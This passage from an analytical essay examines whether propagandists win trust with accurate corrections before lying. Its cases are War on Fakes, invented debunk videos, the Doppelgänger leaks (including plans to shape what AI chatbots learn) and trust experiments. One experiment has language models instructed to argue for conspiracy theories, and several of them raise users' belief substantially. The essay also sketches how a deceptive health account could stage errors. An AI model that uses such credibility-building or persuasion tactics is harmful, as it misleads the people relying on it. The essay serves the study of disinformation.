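Ladislav Bittman was deputy head of the Czechoslovak intelligence service's disinformation department before he defected in 1968. In *The KGB and Soviet Disinformation* (1985), he wrote that a disinformation message must correspond at least partly to reality or to generally accepted views if it is to succeed. A message can meet this condition without containing any truth, as long as it agrees with what people already think. Such agreement is also how a source gains credibility in the simpler of the two Bayesian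 models that Collins and colleagues compared.

Under Bittman's rule, truth makes the message that contains it plausible, whereas in staged corrections the truth in earlier messages is supposed to make the source plausible. A forger who surrounds one invented paragraph with ten real ones follows Bittman's advice, but if the forgery arrives anonymously, no source gains a reputation from it. Cold War doctrine therefore supports the general idea that deceivers need true material, but it is much less informative about publishing that material in advance.

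### War on Fakes

The declared purpose of the Russian channel War on Fakes was to correct other people. It appeared on Telegram, a messaging app with large public channels, on 23 February 2022, the day before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *Russian Telegram channel embraces fact-checking tropes to spread disinformation*, from DFRLab, an Atlantic Council group that traces such campaigns, reports that the channel had 161 subscribers at the end of its first day and more than 625,000 within two weeks. Its posts were soon getting over 30 million views a day. The operators called themselves administrators of non-political channels and stamped images with the word "FAKE" in large red letters.

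The dates of the posts make it unlikely that War on Fakes deliberately built a record of accuracy before spreading serious falsehoods. By 27 February, four days after the launch, the state broadcaster RT was citing the channel for the claim that a widely shared photograph of an injured Ukrainian woman was probably staged. The photograph was real. Four days gave the channel little time to earn trust with accurate corrections, and most of its eventual subscribers had not yet joined.

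They seem to have joined for another reason. RT, its editor-in-chief Margarita Simonyan, the news agency RIA Novosti and the television presenter Vladimir Solovyov all promoted the channel, in some cases the day after it started. DFRLab thinks it likely that much of the growth came from this promotion. The channel probably benefited from the audience's existing trust in state media. Because it appeared independent, its promoters could then cite War on Fakes as an objective source against news from Ukraine. This exchange is more like information laundering, where intermediaries hide the origin of a claim, than like a source earning its own good name.

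In May 2022, DFRLab's *How Russia employs fake fact-checking in its disinformation arsenal* sorted the output of War on Fakes and similar outlets into three types: true or partly true fact-checks, false fact-checks of real news, and debunks of "Ukrainian disinformation" that Ukraine had never spread. Only true checks could serve as staged corrections, and DFRLab gives no examples of them.

*How 'War on Fakes' uses fact-checking to spread pro-Russia propaganda* (Romero, 2022), written for the American fact-checker PolitiFact, describes a partly true check on the channel's website. After Russian troops left the town of Bucha, photographs showed the bodies of civilians in its streets. On 5 April, War on Fakes correctly pointed out that one body was in different positions in different pictures, which readers could confirm by comparing the photographs. The channel concluded that someone had arranged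 the bodies to incriminate Russia. In fact, Ukrainian soldiers had moved bodies off the road because they feared that the Russians had mined the bodies, and satellite images showed bodies in the street while Russian forces still held the town.

Here the reader checks something surprising and finds it true, which is close to the tactic that Porter's account of trust implies. But the true observation and the false conclusion came in the same post. The observation could also serve as evidence for the conclusion, so a reader who accepted both might have done so without thinking any better of War on Fakes as a source.

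The photograph that RT attacked is an example of the second type. It showed Olena Kurilo after an air strike on the town of Chuhuiv, and War on Fakes claimed that another picture, taken two days later, showed the same woman unhurt. DFRLab compared the two faces using facial recognition software and got only 29% confidence that they belonged to the same person. The original picture's metadata dated it to the day of the strike, and Kurilo later spoke in public with the same injuries.

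DFRLab's example of the third type is a Russian Foreign Ministry post that presented a video as Ukrainian disinformation. The video was fake, but no Ukrainian source had spread it, so a follower who checked only whether the footage was genuine would have credited the ministry with a correct debunking.

How much of the channel's output belonged to each type is unknown. Romero reviewed more than 380 of its English items from March to July 2022 and found many falsehoods, starting in the first days of March, but he gives no count of the accurate items. Ben Nimmo, then of DFRLab, made smaller counts for two Russian projects started in 2017. He found that none of the 11 items published in the first month of the Foreign Ministry's page of supposed fact-checks was credible. In four of the first nine articles on RT's FakeCheck, he found inaccuracies and possible bias, with irrelevant or insufficient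 evidence.

FakeCheck shows that a propaganda outlet can publish a fair number of acceptable checks, but the outlet published its bad ones in the same two weeks. To find a deliberate sequence, researchers would have to date and grade all of an outlet's posts and see whether accuracy fell after the audience grew. A steady share of falsehoods would suggest that the outlet mixed true and false posts throughout. War on Fakes published false posts too early to have had a long honest opening, but the proportion of false posts may have changed later.

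The channel also contradicted itself. On 10 March it said that there had been no pregnant women in a bombed maternity hospital in Mariupol, but on 2 April it mentioned pregnant women in the maternity ward. On 8 April it gave one reason for an alleged Ukrainian attack on the Kramatorsk railway station, and the next day it gave a different one. An operator trying to build a reputation for accuracy would have had good reason to avoid contradictions that readers could find by scrolling back.

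The channel's purpose may explain this carelessness. Lukas Andriukaitis, a disinformation researcher at DFRLab, told PolitiFact that Kremlin propaganda tries to convince people that truth is relative, and later told TIME that such channels aim more to seed doubt than to convince large audiences. A deceiver who wants people to believe nobody can succeed by reducing their trust in other sources, even if they don't trust the deceiver much.

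### Who ran it

The operator of War on Fakes was anonymous for about a year, until the website's registration details changed and revealed a name, telephone number and email address. TIME's *Unmasking the Man Behind One of Russia’s Most Popular Propaganda Channels* reports that the British firm Logically used these details to identify Timofey Vasiliev, a former journalist who had worked for organisations with Kremlin ties.

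Vasiliev did gain a reputation, though more for expertise than for accuracy. In September 2021 he had spoken about the dangers of false health information at a state-run foundation's conference. War on Fakes sometimes quoted him as an expert without telling readers that he was behind it. From August 2022 he presented a segment called "Fake Control" on Solovyov's television programme. Logically's head of research saw him partly as an opportunist with good timing. On that view, he took up fact-checking as much to advance his career as to deceive people.

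The European Union describes a more official role. According to the text of its 2023 sanctions, which the database OpenSanctions reproduces, Vasiliev ran War on Fakes and headed the strategic guidance department of ANO Dialog. ANO Dialog is a non-profit organisation that Moscow's information technology department founded in 2019, and the EU links it to Russia's presidential administration. The two descriptions are compatible, since Vasiliev could be ambitious and also work for ANO Dialog.

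In September 2024 the FBI seized 32 internet domains, including waronfakes.com (Murphy, 2024, *FBI seizes Russian fake news domains*). The US Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024) alleges that ANO Dialog and two Russian companies, the Social Design Agency and Structura, used the domains to covertly spread government propaganda under the direction of Russia's presidential administration. Investigators call this campaign Doppelgänger because many of its sites imitated real news outlets. EU DisinfoLab's *Doppelganger hub* reports that War on Fakes shared infrastructure with RRN, a news site the campaign set up in spring 2022.

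This is good evidence of state involvement and of an effort to hide it, but not of staged corrections, because a government can secretly run a fact-checking site without planning to be accurate first. To show that War on Fakes used the tactic, investigators would need to find an instruction to build trust with true checks, or a run of true checks followed by false ones.

### Debunks of videos that nobody had shared

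The videos that Clemson University researchers and ProPublica examined in March 2022 raise the different question of how anyone can establish that a fake never circulated. Patrick Warren of Clemson had been following war footage closely when he came across a video that claimed to expose a Ukrainian trick. Someone had supposedly removed a Ukrainian flag from old footage of a military vehicle and added the letter Z, a Russian marking. Warren looked for anyone who had shared the doctored footage and found nobody.

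He then found more videos of the same kind. Searches of social media and elsewhere turned up none of the alleged fakes, and none of the debunking videos cited an instance of a Ukrainian fake being shared. This was suggestive but not conclusive, because a post may disappear or circulate in private groups that a search can't reach.

Stronger evidence came from the video files. A video file can carry metadata, a hidden record that may include the names of the clips used to make it. A genuine debunking video would combine two files, the circulating fake and the original footage. In two of the Russian videos, the metadata listed the same file twice. The maker had apparently copied one clip, captioned the first copy as a Ukrainian fake and presented the second as the truth. The researchers made a test video from two copies of a single clip and confirmed that the clip's name appeared twice in the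 metadata.

For those two videos, there is direct evidence that the person who debunked the fake also made it. The case for the others rests on the failed searches and the videos' similarity, although the metadata of a third video suggested that somebody had added effects with software for recording video games. ProPublica could not establish who made the videos, or whether more than one person did.

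The makers of the fake fact-checks could have corrected real errors instead, which would have embarrassed Ukraine and held up to any check. A popular video of the "Ghost of Kyiv", a pilot who had supposedly shot down six Russian aircraft, came from a computer game. Ukrainian officials also announced that 13 border guards on a Black Sea island had died, then acknowledged that the Russians had captured them alive.

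The corrections in these videos contain their own payload, that Ukrainians fabricate evidence, but they may also have prepared viewers to doubt later evidence. Warren thought the makers wanted Russian speakers to become suspicious whenever they saw destroyed Russian equipment. If so, the payload claim might be a conclusion that viewers reached themselves, days later, that a real photograph was fake. That would loosely be a sequence, in which the trust gained by the first video is used to discredit true evidence rather than to promote a false story. No one tested whether people who had seen the videos became more likely to reject real footage.

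The spread of the videos is better documented. They got more than a million views on Telegram, and on 1 March the state television station Channel One showed a screenshot from one as a warning to inexperienced viewers. Joan Donovan, then at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, pointed out that such videos don't need a large audience of their own, because major Russian media can cite them as proof that Ukraine spreads disinformation online.

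### Borrowing a fact-checker's appearance

A deceiver can try to gain a fact-checker's credibility without first correcting any falsehoods. On 19 November 2019, during a televised election debate between Boris Johnson and Jeremy Corbyn, the Conservative Party's press office renamed its Twitter account "factcheckUK" and changed its logo. The account posted criticism of Corbyn's statements as though it were checking them, and the party restored the original name after the debate. The fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change inappropriate and misleading, and Twitter threatened to act if the party did it again.

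The account had no track record as a fact-checker and could not build one in a single evening. Anyone who looked could see that its handle still identified the Conservative press office. The press office relied on the reputation that real fact-checkers had earned, and hoped that people scrolling past would trust the name and logo.

War on Fakes may have worked in much the same way. DFRLab suggests that its format exploits authority bias (the tendency to trust people because of their position) and a preference for information that looks professional and laborious. Satellite images with red circles, for example, give the impression of careful work. If readers are responding to the format, the outlet's first post can be as convincing as its hundredth, and it doesn't need to publish accurate corrections to be believed. DFRLab did not test this explanation on readers.

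If readers trust a fact-checker only because of its format, they should believe a new outlet with the right look at once, and they should be no more likely to accept a falsehood after ten accurate checks than after none. If the track record matters, belief should grow with the number of accurate checks. We can't tell from the case reports which explanation is right, because War on Fakes had the format, powerful promoters and a sympathetic audience from its first week.

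The Global Fact-Checking Network borrows credibility on a larger scale. This Russian organisation began work in 2025, and its founders include the state news agency TASS and a sister organisation of ANO Dialog. Its name closely resembles that of the International Fact-Checking Network, whose members must pass an outside assessment. A commentator who speaks as an expert of the Russian network therefore has a title that sounds equivalent to one from the international network.

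An example from 30 September 2026 shows how Russian media use that title. *В GFCN заявили, что европейские СМИ пестрят противоречивыми фейками о России* (Карымова, 2026), published by the state news site Vesti, reported comments made to TASS by a Romanian blogger who is an expert of the network. The blogger said that European media were full of contradictory fakes about Russia, and that the same agencies claimed one day that Russia had run out of soldiers and the next that it would attack Europe within five years.

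This story is presented as a debunk, but it contains little that can be checked. The two claims are compatible, because a country that is short of soldiers now could rebuild its army in five years. Even if they contradicted each other, that would not show which one was false. The story's authority comes from the expert's title and from repetition, including in another outlet that got the quotation from one of the network's founders. The story does not add to a record of accurate corrections, and it is not evidence that the network is trying to build one.

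### What the leaked Doppelgänger documents describe

Internal documents could provide the evidence of a plan that published posts lack, and several sets appeared in 2026. The most relevant set became public in October. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation for the exiled Russian outlet The Insider, used hacked correspondence between the presidential administration and the Social Design Agency.

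One proposal in it comes close to credibility laundering. According to dekoder's summary of the investigation, *„Nuklearpsychose erzeugen“* (2026), planners suggested a network of Telegram channels for Ukrainian readers that would carry real Ukrainian news as well as pro-Russian narratives. The trust gained this way would make readers less resistant to targeted doses of Kremlin propaganda. It is unclear whether anyone carried out the idea.

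The planners expected true material to win readers' trust, and that trust to make readers less wary of a later falsehood from the same source. This is most of the tactic, but the channels were to repeat news rather than correct errors. It is also uncertain when the lies were to begin. A channel could publish only news for six months and then start to lie, or it could include a false story every day from the start, as British radio propagandists did during the Second World War.

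Real news might have served the planners better than easy corrections. Some true Ukrainian news is bad for Russia, and readers may assume that a Russian channel would never publish it. A report of a Russian defeat would then be strong evidence that the channel was Ukrainian, much as a seller's criticism of its own product is strong evidence of honesty. The planners would have had to help spread news of the defeat. But if Ukrainian readers could get the same news anywhere, publishing it would do Russia little further harm, and readers who knew that would have little reason to treat the report as evidence that the channel was Ukrainian.

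Other parts of the leak describe ordinary fabrication. The agency had a manual for making fakes, which its staff called "augmented reality". *Як працює російська мережа фейків Doppelgänger для дискредитації України*, by the Ukrainian outlet Texty, lists the manual's techniques, which include inserting objects into real footage, replacing faces, dubbing a new script over a video and filming actors among props that suggest Germany, Italy or Britain. Texty also describes false stories from 2023 about the Ukrainian defence minister's supposed homes in Cannes, Dubai and Madrid, which appeared during real scandals over army purchases. These stories follow Bittman's rule, because the scandals made them plausible without readers having to trust the outlet that published them.

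The documents reported in November came from a separate hack, of the site RRN. Cristo (2026) reports in *Revealed* that they list more than 500 interviewees from over 50 countries, including former officers and politicians from NATO states. Cristo says ANO Dialog coordinated this work, in which invented news brands used real people to appear respectable. A former member of the British parliament lends a site some of his standing by appearing on it, so the credibility came from someone else, as it did with factcheckUK.

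*Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), a June report for Bloomberg, describes an earlier leak about plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites and sham think tanks. The Social Design Agency wanted them to capture search traffic and influence the information AI chatbots have about politics. A reference site would suit staged accuracy because it could hold thousands of correct entries about rivers and chemical elements alongside a few false ones about a war. But the reported aim was to control the sources that search engines and language models use, which might work even if no reader came to trust the site.

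The leaks contain a plan to build trust with true material and then use that trust to spread propaganda. They contain no known instruction to build trust through corrections, and no proof that the plan was carried out. They show that professional propagandists thought the idea worth proposing, but not that it works, and contractors who need a client's money have reasons to sound confident.

### Reach, belief and the cases people remember

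The leaks also show how the agency reported its results. Lyndell describes a folder for the presidential administration that collected reposts of a false story about yachts bought for Volodymyr Zelensky's circle. The folder also included other people's efforts to debunk the story, which could serve as proof that it had been noticed. Ilya Gambashidze, the agency's head, wrote that its narratives were becoming part of how Western citizens saw the world, but The Insider judges that the team had more failures than successes.

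The figures for War on Fakes have a similar weakness. A view may come from a believer, a sceptic, a journalist or someone who scrolled past. Even the 700,000 subscribers that DFRLab reported in May 2022 are weak evidence of how many people changed their minds. Andriukaitis thinks that people who already accept the Kremlin's narratives look for supporting facts and find them in such a channel. If so, the channel could gain a huge audience without deceiving anyone new.

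War on Fakes also started channels in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German and Spanish, but TIME reports that most of them stopped posting in the summer of 2022 because they failed to gain subscribers. They used the same format as the Russian channel, and Russian embassies helped to promote the English website. But they lacked an audience that watched Russian state television and wanted to hear that reports of atrocities were false. This rough comparison suggests that existing sympathy mattered more than the fact-checking, although competition and the quality of translation may also have played a part.

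The evidence is better in Garbo's case. The British knew from decrypted messages that the German high command had accepted his story, and they could compare this with what German troops did. Few studies of modern propaganda have evidence as good as the enemy's own messages. But the Germans had trusted Garbo for years, so their belief in one report doesn't show how much his late warning of 6 June contributed to it.

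Garbo's case is probably well known partly because his deception succeeded, his side won and kept the files, and he published an autobiography in 1985. An agent whose handlers noticed that his warnings were always late would be less likely to be written about. This selection could make the method seem much more reliable than it is. Suppose that twenty agents send late truths before an important lie, and the lie succeeds for five of them. If later writers describe four of the five successes but only one of the fifteen failures, a reader will find four successes in five cases and conclude that the method works 80% of the time, when the true figure is 25%.

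For fake fact-checkers, the bias may be the opposite. War on Fakes drew researchers' attention because it grew so fast, and Warren spotted the invented debunks because he could find no trace of the fakes they supposedly exposed. An operator who published two years of accurate corrections and then told one well-chosen lie might never be investigated. Followers would probably take the lie for an honest mistake, and the case would not appear in any report.

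## Experiments on people: does correcting others, or oneself, win trust?

An account that corrects other people's false claims may lose some trust by doing so. In two experiments, marketing researcher Randy Stein and Caroline Meyersohn found that readers are more suspicious of journalists who correct false claims than of those who confirm true ones. They summarise the work in *Readers are more suspicious of journalists providing corrections than journalists providing confirmations* (Nieman Lab, 2024). The result casts doubt on the tactic's first step, in which corrections are supposed to raise or preserve trust.

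### Journalists who correct and journalists who confirm

In the first experiment, participants rated eight political or economic claims from 1 to 9 for how likely each was to be true. They then read a real fact-check of one claim, such as the false claim that congressional salaries had risen by 231% in 30 years. Some read a confirmation and others a correction, and all rated how much they distrusted the journalist. About 10% expressed strong distrust after a confirmation, compared with about 22% after a correction.

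The second experiment used marketing claims, such as a brand's promise that its cooking hacks would save time, and did not label the articles as fact-checks. Readers again felt more distrust toward journalists who corrected claims. Dolan (2024), in *People trust journalists less when they debunk misinformation*, reports 691 participants for each experiment, though one of these figures may be a mistake.

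The effect held even when the correction agreed with what readers already thought. Stein told Dolan that someone who had rated a claim as probably false could still be "a bit suspicious of the person pointing it out". In Collins and colleagues' simpler Bayesian model, a source gains credibility by agreeing with the receiver, whether it confirms a claim or corrects one, but these readers seem to have treated confirmations and corrections differently.

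Stein and Meyersohn found three differences that may explain why. Readers found corrections more surprising than confirmations, wanted more evidence before believing them, and more often thought the journalist was exploiting the subject to push an agenda or get attention. More broadly, Stein argues that people intuitively expect one another not to be negative, and that telling someone they are wrong is negative. He told Cal Poly Pomona, his university, that negative information draws attention but also makes people question the motives of whoever provides it.

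However, the experiments covered only claims that participants found plausible at first, and a deceiver would choose claims that hardly anyone finds plausible. Stein assumes that people don't object when someone debunks a claim they already strongly disbelieve, but he and Meyersohn did not test this. Their explanations give some reason to agree with him. Few readers would be surprised to read that an onion in the sock does not cure pneumonia, or would demand more evidence. They might still wonder about the motive, since someone who refutes something so silly could easily seem to want attention.

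If Stein is right, a deceiver who refutes easy falsehoods avoids a penalty but doesn't necessarily gain trust. An account that debunks the onion cure might end up as trusted as one that confirms that vaccines prevent measles, without either being trusted more than before it posted.

The experiments can't show whether corrections lower trust, because every participant read either a correction or a confirmation. Both kinds of article may raise trust, with confirmations raising it more. To find out, researchers would need a third group that read an ordinary article, or ratings of the same journalist from before the fact-check.

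### Fact-checks compared with none

*Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* reports two controlled experiments in Chile, with 1,472 participants in total. People who read political fact-checks held more accurate beliefs afterwards, but they trusted the news less and thought the media more biased than people in the control groups did. The loss of trust was greatest when the fact-check debunked a falsehood that suited the reader's own politics.

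This is better evidence that corrections can reduce trust, although it concerns trust in news and the media generally. A reader who learns that a political falsehood is going around might think worse of the press but no worse of the outlet that exposed it. People could even admire a particular fact-checker because they distrust everybody else.

*Checking facts and fighting back* explains that theory alone doesn't predict whether fact-checking raises or lowers trust, because people may take it as a sign of bias or as a sign that journalists are pursuing the truth and holding powerful people to account. The Chilean results suggest that how people take it depends partly on whose falsehood the journalist attacks. A deceiver can exploit this by refuting only the other side's errors. Stein made a similar point about PolitiFact: he thought people wouldn't really like it unless it was entirely on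 their side.

Shared opinions may explain much of the trust that correctors gain. *Processing political misinformation* identifies perceived similarity in thinking as a key determinant of a source's credibility. It also reports that a corrector's perceived trustworthiness seems to matter more than expertise for whether people accept the correction. A health account that mocks remedies its followers already mock might gain trust because they see it as like-minded. It could get the same benefit from voicing another opinion they share, without correcting anything.

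Corrections can also change how people judge claims that nobody has corrected. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites an experiment in which labels on some false headlines made unlabelled ones seem more accurate. This would help a deceiver who presents a new falsehood without a warning, beside several that are labelled false. But the same paper cites other experiments in which fact-checks, media literacy lessons and news coverage of misinformation made true information less credible too, which would work against the deceiver. None of these experiments tested whether people believed a new falsehood from the source that had done the correcting.

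### Models that argued for conspiracy theories

If debunking earned much trust, a source that debunks should at least earn more of it than one that spreads falsehoods. Four experiments with 3,996 US adults compared the two. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model instructed to argue for or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers kept only those whose first rating was between 25 and 75.

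In the last experiment, the researchers assigned participants at random to one of four models.

| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | Change in belief when told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | up 23.2 points | down 17.1 points |
| Grok 4 | up 20.9 points | down 18.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | up 16.1 points | down 25.3 points |

The fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theory it was told to promote, so belief in the theory fell by 14 points even among the people it was supposed to persuade.

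The researchers also asked participants to rate their general trust in AI technologies like ChatGPT. In their summary and discussion, they write that trust rose more after a model argued for a conspiracy theory than after it argued against one. In one sentence of their detailed results, they report the opposite, apparently by mistake. Either way, the difference was small, at 0.09, probably in standard deviations. Participants also rated the models that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative and collaborative.

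People who are undecided about a theory therefore don't noticeably trust a debunker more than someone who is misleading them. They can't check the facts during the conversation, and both models supply plenty. But these were not easy falsehoods, and neither were Stein and Meyersohn's plausible claims. The question was also about AI in general, not the model the participant had just talked to.

The belief ratings suggest that a deceiver may not need staged corrections. Three of the models raised people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 16 to 23 points in a single conversation, without first building a record of accuracy. Participants may already have had some trust in the models. Across the experiments, people who said they trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. Earlier corrections might matter more for a new account with no reputation than for a well-known chatbot.

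Some participants had talked to a model instructed to promote a theory. After the conversation, the researchers told all of them that they had probably seen false claims. Each then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and the first model's instructions, and which rebutted the claims one by one. Afterwards, these participants typically believed the theory less than they had before the first conversation.

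A payload claim is thus easy to discredit if somebody corrects it immediately and thoroughly. Followers of the health account would rarely get such a correction. Nobody would explain the owner's plan to them and list the errors, and some would have stopped taking their tablets by the time a doctor objected.

### News outlets that retract a story

People say they think somewhat better of news organisations that correct their own mistakes, but experiments have found little benefit. *The Corrections Dilemma*, by Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, describes a Swedish experiment in which people trusted a news article no more when it included a correction of a minor error about the cost of a water park.

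Freitag and colleagues used imitation Twitter feeds to test a more serious error on 2,862 Americans. Everyone first saw a tweet in which the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) reported that a man had left Toronto to become an executioner for the terrorist group ISIS. The story came from a real source whose account was later discredited. Participants then saw a second feed. In some versions the CBC retracted its story, in some a third party questioned it, in some both happened, and in one nobody mentioned it.

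The retraction greatly reduced belief in the false story. In the group that saw nothing more about the story, 63.3% still thought that a Canadian had become an ISIS executioner, compared with 53.2% after the third party's tweet and only 19.0% after the retraction. Trust in the CBC fell by 0.11 points on a four-point scale after the retraction and by 0.06 after the third party's criticism. The researchers call this the corrections dilemma, because an outlet that tells its readers about an error loses some of their trust.

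The two tweets didn't reveal the error equally clearly, so the greater loss of trust after the retraction doesn't show that admitting an error is more damaging than being caught. The third party only asked why the CBC had relied on such a source, and more than half of the people who read this went on believing the story. Many of them may not have realised that the CBC had got anything wrong. The retraction lowered the share of believers by 44 percentage points, and trust fell by about 0.025 points for every ten points of lost belief. After the criticism, trust fell by about 0.06 points for every ten. The researchers did not make this rough calculation, but it suggests that an outlet loses less trust over an error it admits than over one that a critic establishes equally well.

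People in the comparison group never learned of the error, so the 0.11 includes the loss of trust from other participants learning that the CBC had published a false story, as well as any effect of how they learned it. The CBC's admission might even have reduced that loss.

An outlet deciding whether to hide a mistake needs to know how much trust it would lose from the mistake and the correction together, and so does a deceiver thinking of planting one. A health account that posts a wrong dose and apologises the next morning has told all its followers that it makes mistakes about doses. Freitag and colleagues found that trust fell most among people who trusted the mass media most. If social media accounts are similar, the apology would reduce trust most among the followers who were already likely to believe the deceiver's new falsehood.

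### A chatbot that takes back what it said

The results look much better for self-correction in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026). Participants made small talk with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which asked about their day and said it liked Italian food. When the conversation turned to health, Drew made a false statement, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants received a correction from Drew, from a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or from a webpage.

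All three corrections reduced belief in the false statement by similar amounts, between 2.6 and 3 points on a seven-point scale. But participants thought better of Drew when it had corrected itself.

| Who corrected Drew | Drew's trustworthiness (of 7) | Drew's expertise (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| A webpage | 4.76 | 4.78 |

Sen and Lee recruited 120 people, though their statistical tests appear to cover only 102. The differences of about 0.8 points are therefore imprecise, but they are probably too large to be due to chance.

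Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction repaired the error without damaging Drew's credibility. Their design doesn't show this, because Drew made a mistake in all three groups and nobody rated its trustworthiness beforehand. The self-correcting Drew scored 5.6, which would be a loss if people would have given an error-free Drew 6.2, but a gain if they would have given it 5.2. The experiment shows only that a source keeps more trust by correcting itself than by having someone else correct it.

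Participants' comments give more support to the idea that correction wins trust. Some took Drew's correction as a sign of honesty, and one wrote that knowing Drew could correct misinformation made them trust its statements more. Another wrote that "misinformation on a small scale makes the bot feel more real". When the correction came from another source, Drew's earlier friendliness could count against it, as with one participant in the Dr. Kerry group who decided that Drew had been friendly to cover up its wish to lie.

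The source that admitted its error was rated as more expert than the one that others had to correct, which is surprising because admitting an error ought to make a source look less knowledgeable. Every version of Drew had made the same mistake, but the self-correcting one had at least shown that it could find the right answer.

The ratings of Dr. Kerry offer a little evidence about whether correcting others wins trust. Participants who saw it correct Drew gave it 5.29 for trustworthiness and 5.59 for expertise, well above their ratings of Drew. But Dr. Kerry had a doctor's title and had made no mistakes, so participants might have rated it just as highly if it had corrected nobody.

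People who had told Drew more about themselves also changed their minds more when Drew corrected itself, though not when Dr. Kerry or the webpage did. The correlation was 0.38 in a group of fewer than 40 people, so the true correlation could be much weaker. If it holds up, it suggests a variation on the tactic in which the payload claim is itself a self-correction. For example, the health account could write that it used to recommend blood pressure tablets, but has looked at the evidence again and was wrong. Loyal followers might find this more convincing than if the account simply recommended the extract. This is a guess, because all of Drew's corrections were true.

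Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch (2024), in *Imperfectly Human*, made a comparison missing from Drew's experiment, between agents who corrected their own typing mistakes and agents who made none. As Sen and Lee summarise it, people found the agents who corrected themselves more humanlike and capable. Fixing a typo shows that the writer is paying attention and is probably not an automatic script, but typos have little to do with whether the writer tells the truth. A reader could like an account that corrected its spelling of "aspirin" and still be alarmed by one that got the dose wrong.

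### Admitting doubts about one's own work

In theory, a statement that harms the speaker's own interests is much stronger evidence of honesty than an easy refutation. Persuasion researchers have long studied such admissions, along with two-sided messages, which give the case for and against a position.

Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021), in *No harm in being self-corrective*, tested whether people trust scientists more when they doubt their own work. In the first study, 337 people read an interview with a fictional psychologist, Dr. Romberg, who volunteered either that he now doubted one of his old findings or that he had no doubts about it. Readers of the doubtful version rated his integrity and benevolence higher, but did not rate his expertise or the credibility of his future findings significantly higher.

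This first study had the same weakness as the comparison between correcting and confirming journalists, since the gap could have come from admiration for the doubter or dislike of the man who had no doubts. The second study therefore added a neutral version in which the scientist described his finding without mentioning doubts. The analysis of this part covered 288 people.

| What the scientist said about his old finding | Integrity and benevolence (of 6) | Expertise (of 6) | Credibility of future research (of 6) |
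|---|---|---|---|
| He had some doubts | 5.00 | 5.14 | 4.28 |
| Nothing about doubts | 4.79 | 5.10 | 4.24 |
| He had no doubts | 4.23 | 4.56 | 3.63 |

The doubter did not score significantly higher on any of these measures than the scientist who said nothing. The man without doubts scored lower than both. Most of the apparent reward for self-criticism was a penalty for overconfidence, which a source could avoid by saying nothing.

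Admissions against interest may still work, despite this result. The scientist gave up very little by calling an old result preliminary, and readers may expect any sensible researcher to say so, honest or not. If they do, the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. A seller who tells customers not to buy gives up money, and nobody in this experiment had to make that kind of sacrifice.

Altenmüller and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on a science blogger who admitted overstating a result. Readers thought the blogger less expert, but higher in integrity and benevolence. A deceiver who plants an error in order to correct it hopes to gain trust in the same way, even at some loss of perceived expertise. Dr. Romberg may have kept his reputation for expertise because he said he had since learned better methods, which made his admission sound like progress.

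Promising to do better worked more reliably than admitting a fault. In another part of the second study, a scientist who intended to adopt reforms such as sharing his data scored 4.98 for integrity and benevolence, against 4.38 for one who was undecided and 4.03 for one who refused. Readers also expected his future research to be more credible. In the first study, a promise to adopt some reforms helped as much as a promise to adopt many. This would suit a deceiver, because promises take less effort than corrections and readers can't check them straight away. However, the undecided scientist had declined to commit himself when asked, and might have scored higher if the subject had never come up.

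Related advice is to disclose bad news before anyone else does. Freitag and colleagues could test this with the participants who saw both the CBC's retraction and the third party's criticism. Trust fell by 0.17 points when the retraction came first and by 0.14 when the criticism did, a difference that could be due to chance. Both tweets appeared in the same short feed, so participants perhaps saw them only seconds apart. An outlet that admits an error a week before its critics discover it might lose less trust.

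### What a deceiver would have to compare

Most of the disagreement between these experiments disappears once one looks at what each group of researchers compared.

| Experiment | What the source did | Compared with | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein and Meyersohn, as reported by Dolan | Corrected others | Confirming a claim | Lower |
| *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* | Corrected others | Control groups | Lower, for news in general |
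| Freitag and colleagues | Retracted its own story | Readers never learning of the error | Slightly lower |
| Sen and Lee | Corrected its own error | Others correcting the same error | Higher |
| Altenmüller and colleagues | Admitted doubts | Saying nothing about doubts | No clear difference |
| Altenmüller and colleagues | Admitted doubts | Denying any doubts | Higher, for integrity and benevolence |

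Correcting oneself wins more trust than being corrected by others or denying all doubt. But it wins no more trust, or slightly less, than if the audience never hears of any fault.

Drew's experiment is encouraging for the editors of an honest newspaper that has already printed a false story, since they must choose between admitting it and waiting for someone to find out. A deceiver who is considering a planted error could simply not make one, so the right comparison is with a source that made no errors. So far, only corrected typing mistakes have done better than that. Planting an error therefore looks like a poor way to gain trust, unless followers were going to find real errors anyway.

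Instead of debunking false claims, the deceiver could confirm true ones. Stein and Meyersohn's results suggest that this would work better, at least when the claims are plausible. Alex Jones's "gay bomb" story worked this way, and the health account could do the same by reporting that doctors really do use maggots to clean wounds. Followers would check, find it was true and perhaps remember who had told them, and nobody would have to hear that they were wrong.

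Average ratings may also poorly predict what happens to a real account, because its readers can leave. Suppose that readers who strongly distrust a journalist stop reading and everyone else stays. On Stein and Meyersohn's figures, 780 of 1,000 readers would remain after a correction and 900 after a confirmation. The debunking account would have a smaller but still large audience, without the readers most likely to question its later posts.

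It could make up the difference if its posts reached about 15% more people. Stein's remark that negative information draws attention suggests this is possible. But *Fact-check?* cites a survey experiment in four countries in which people were more willing to engage with fact-checks framed as confirmations than with those framed as refutations. Refutations of ridiculous claims may be an exception, because people enjoy sharing them, but people may then remember the onion claim and forget who debunked it.

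## Experiments on people: an accurate record followed by a falsehood

Some researchers have gone beyond single corrections and let a source build a record of accuracy before it lied. Jones and colleagues did this with a chatbot that discussed quiz questions, and Ettinger and Jehiel did it with a game played for money. In both cases, the lie often deceived people who had seen an accurate record.

### Four questions, then a fifth

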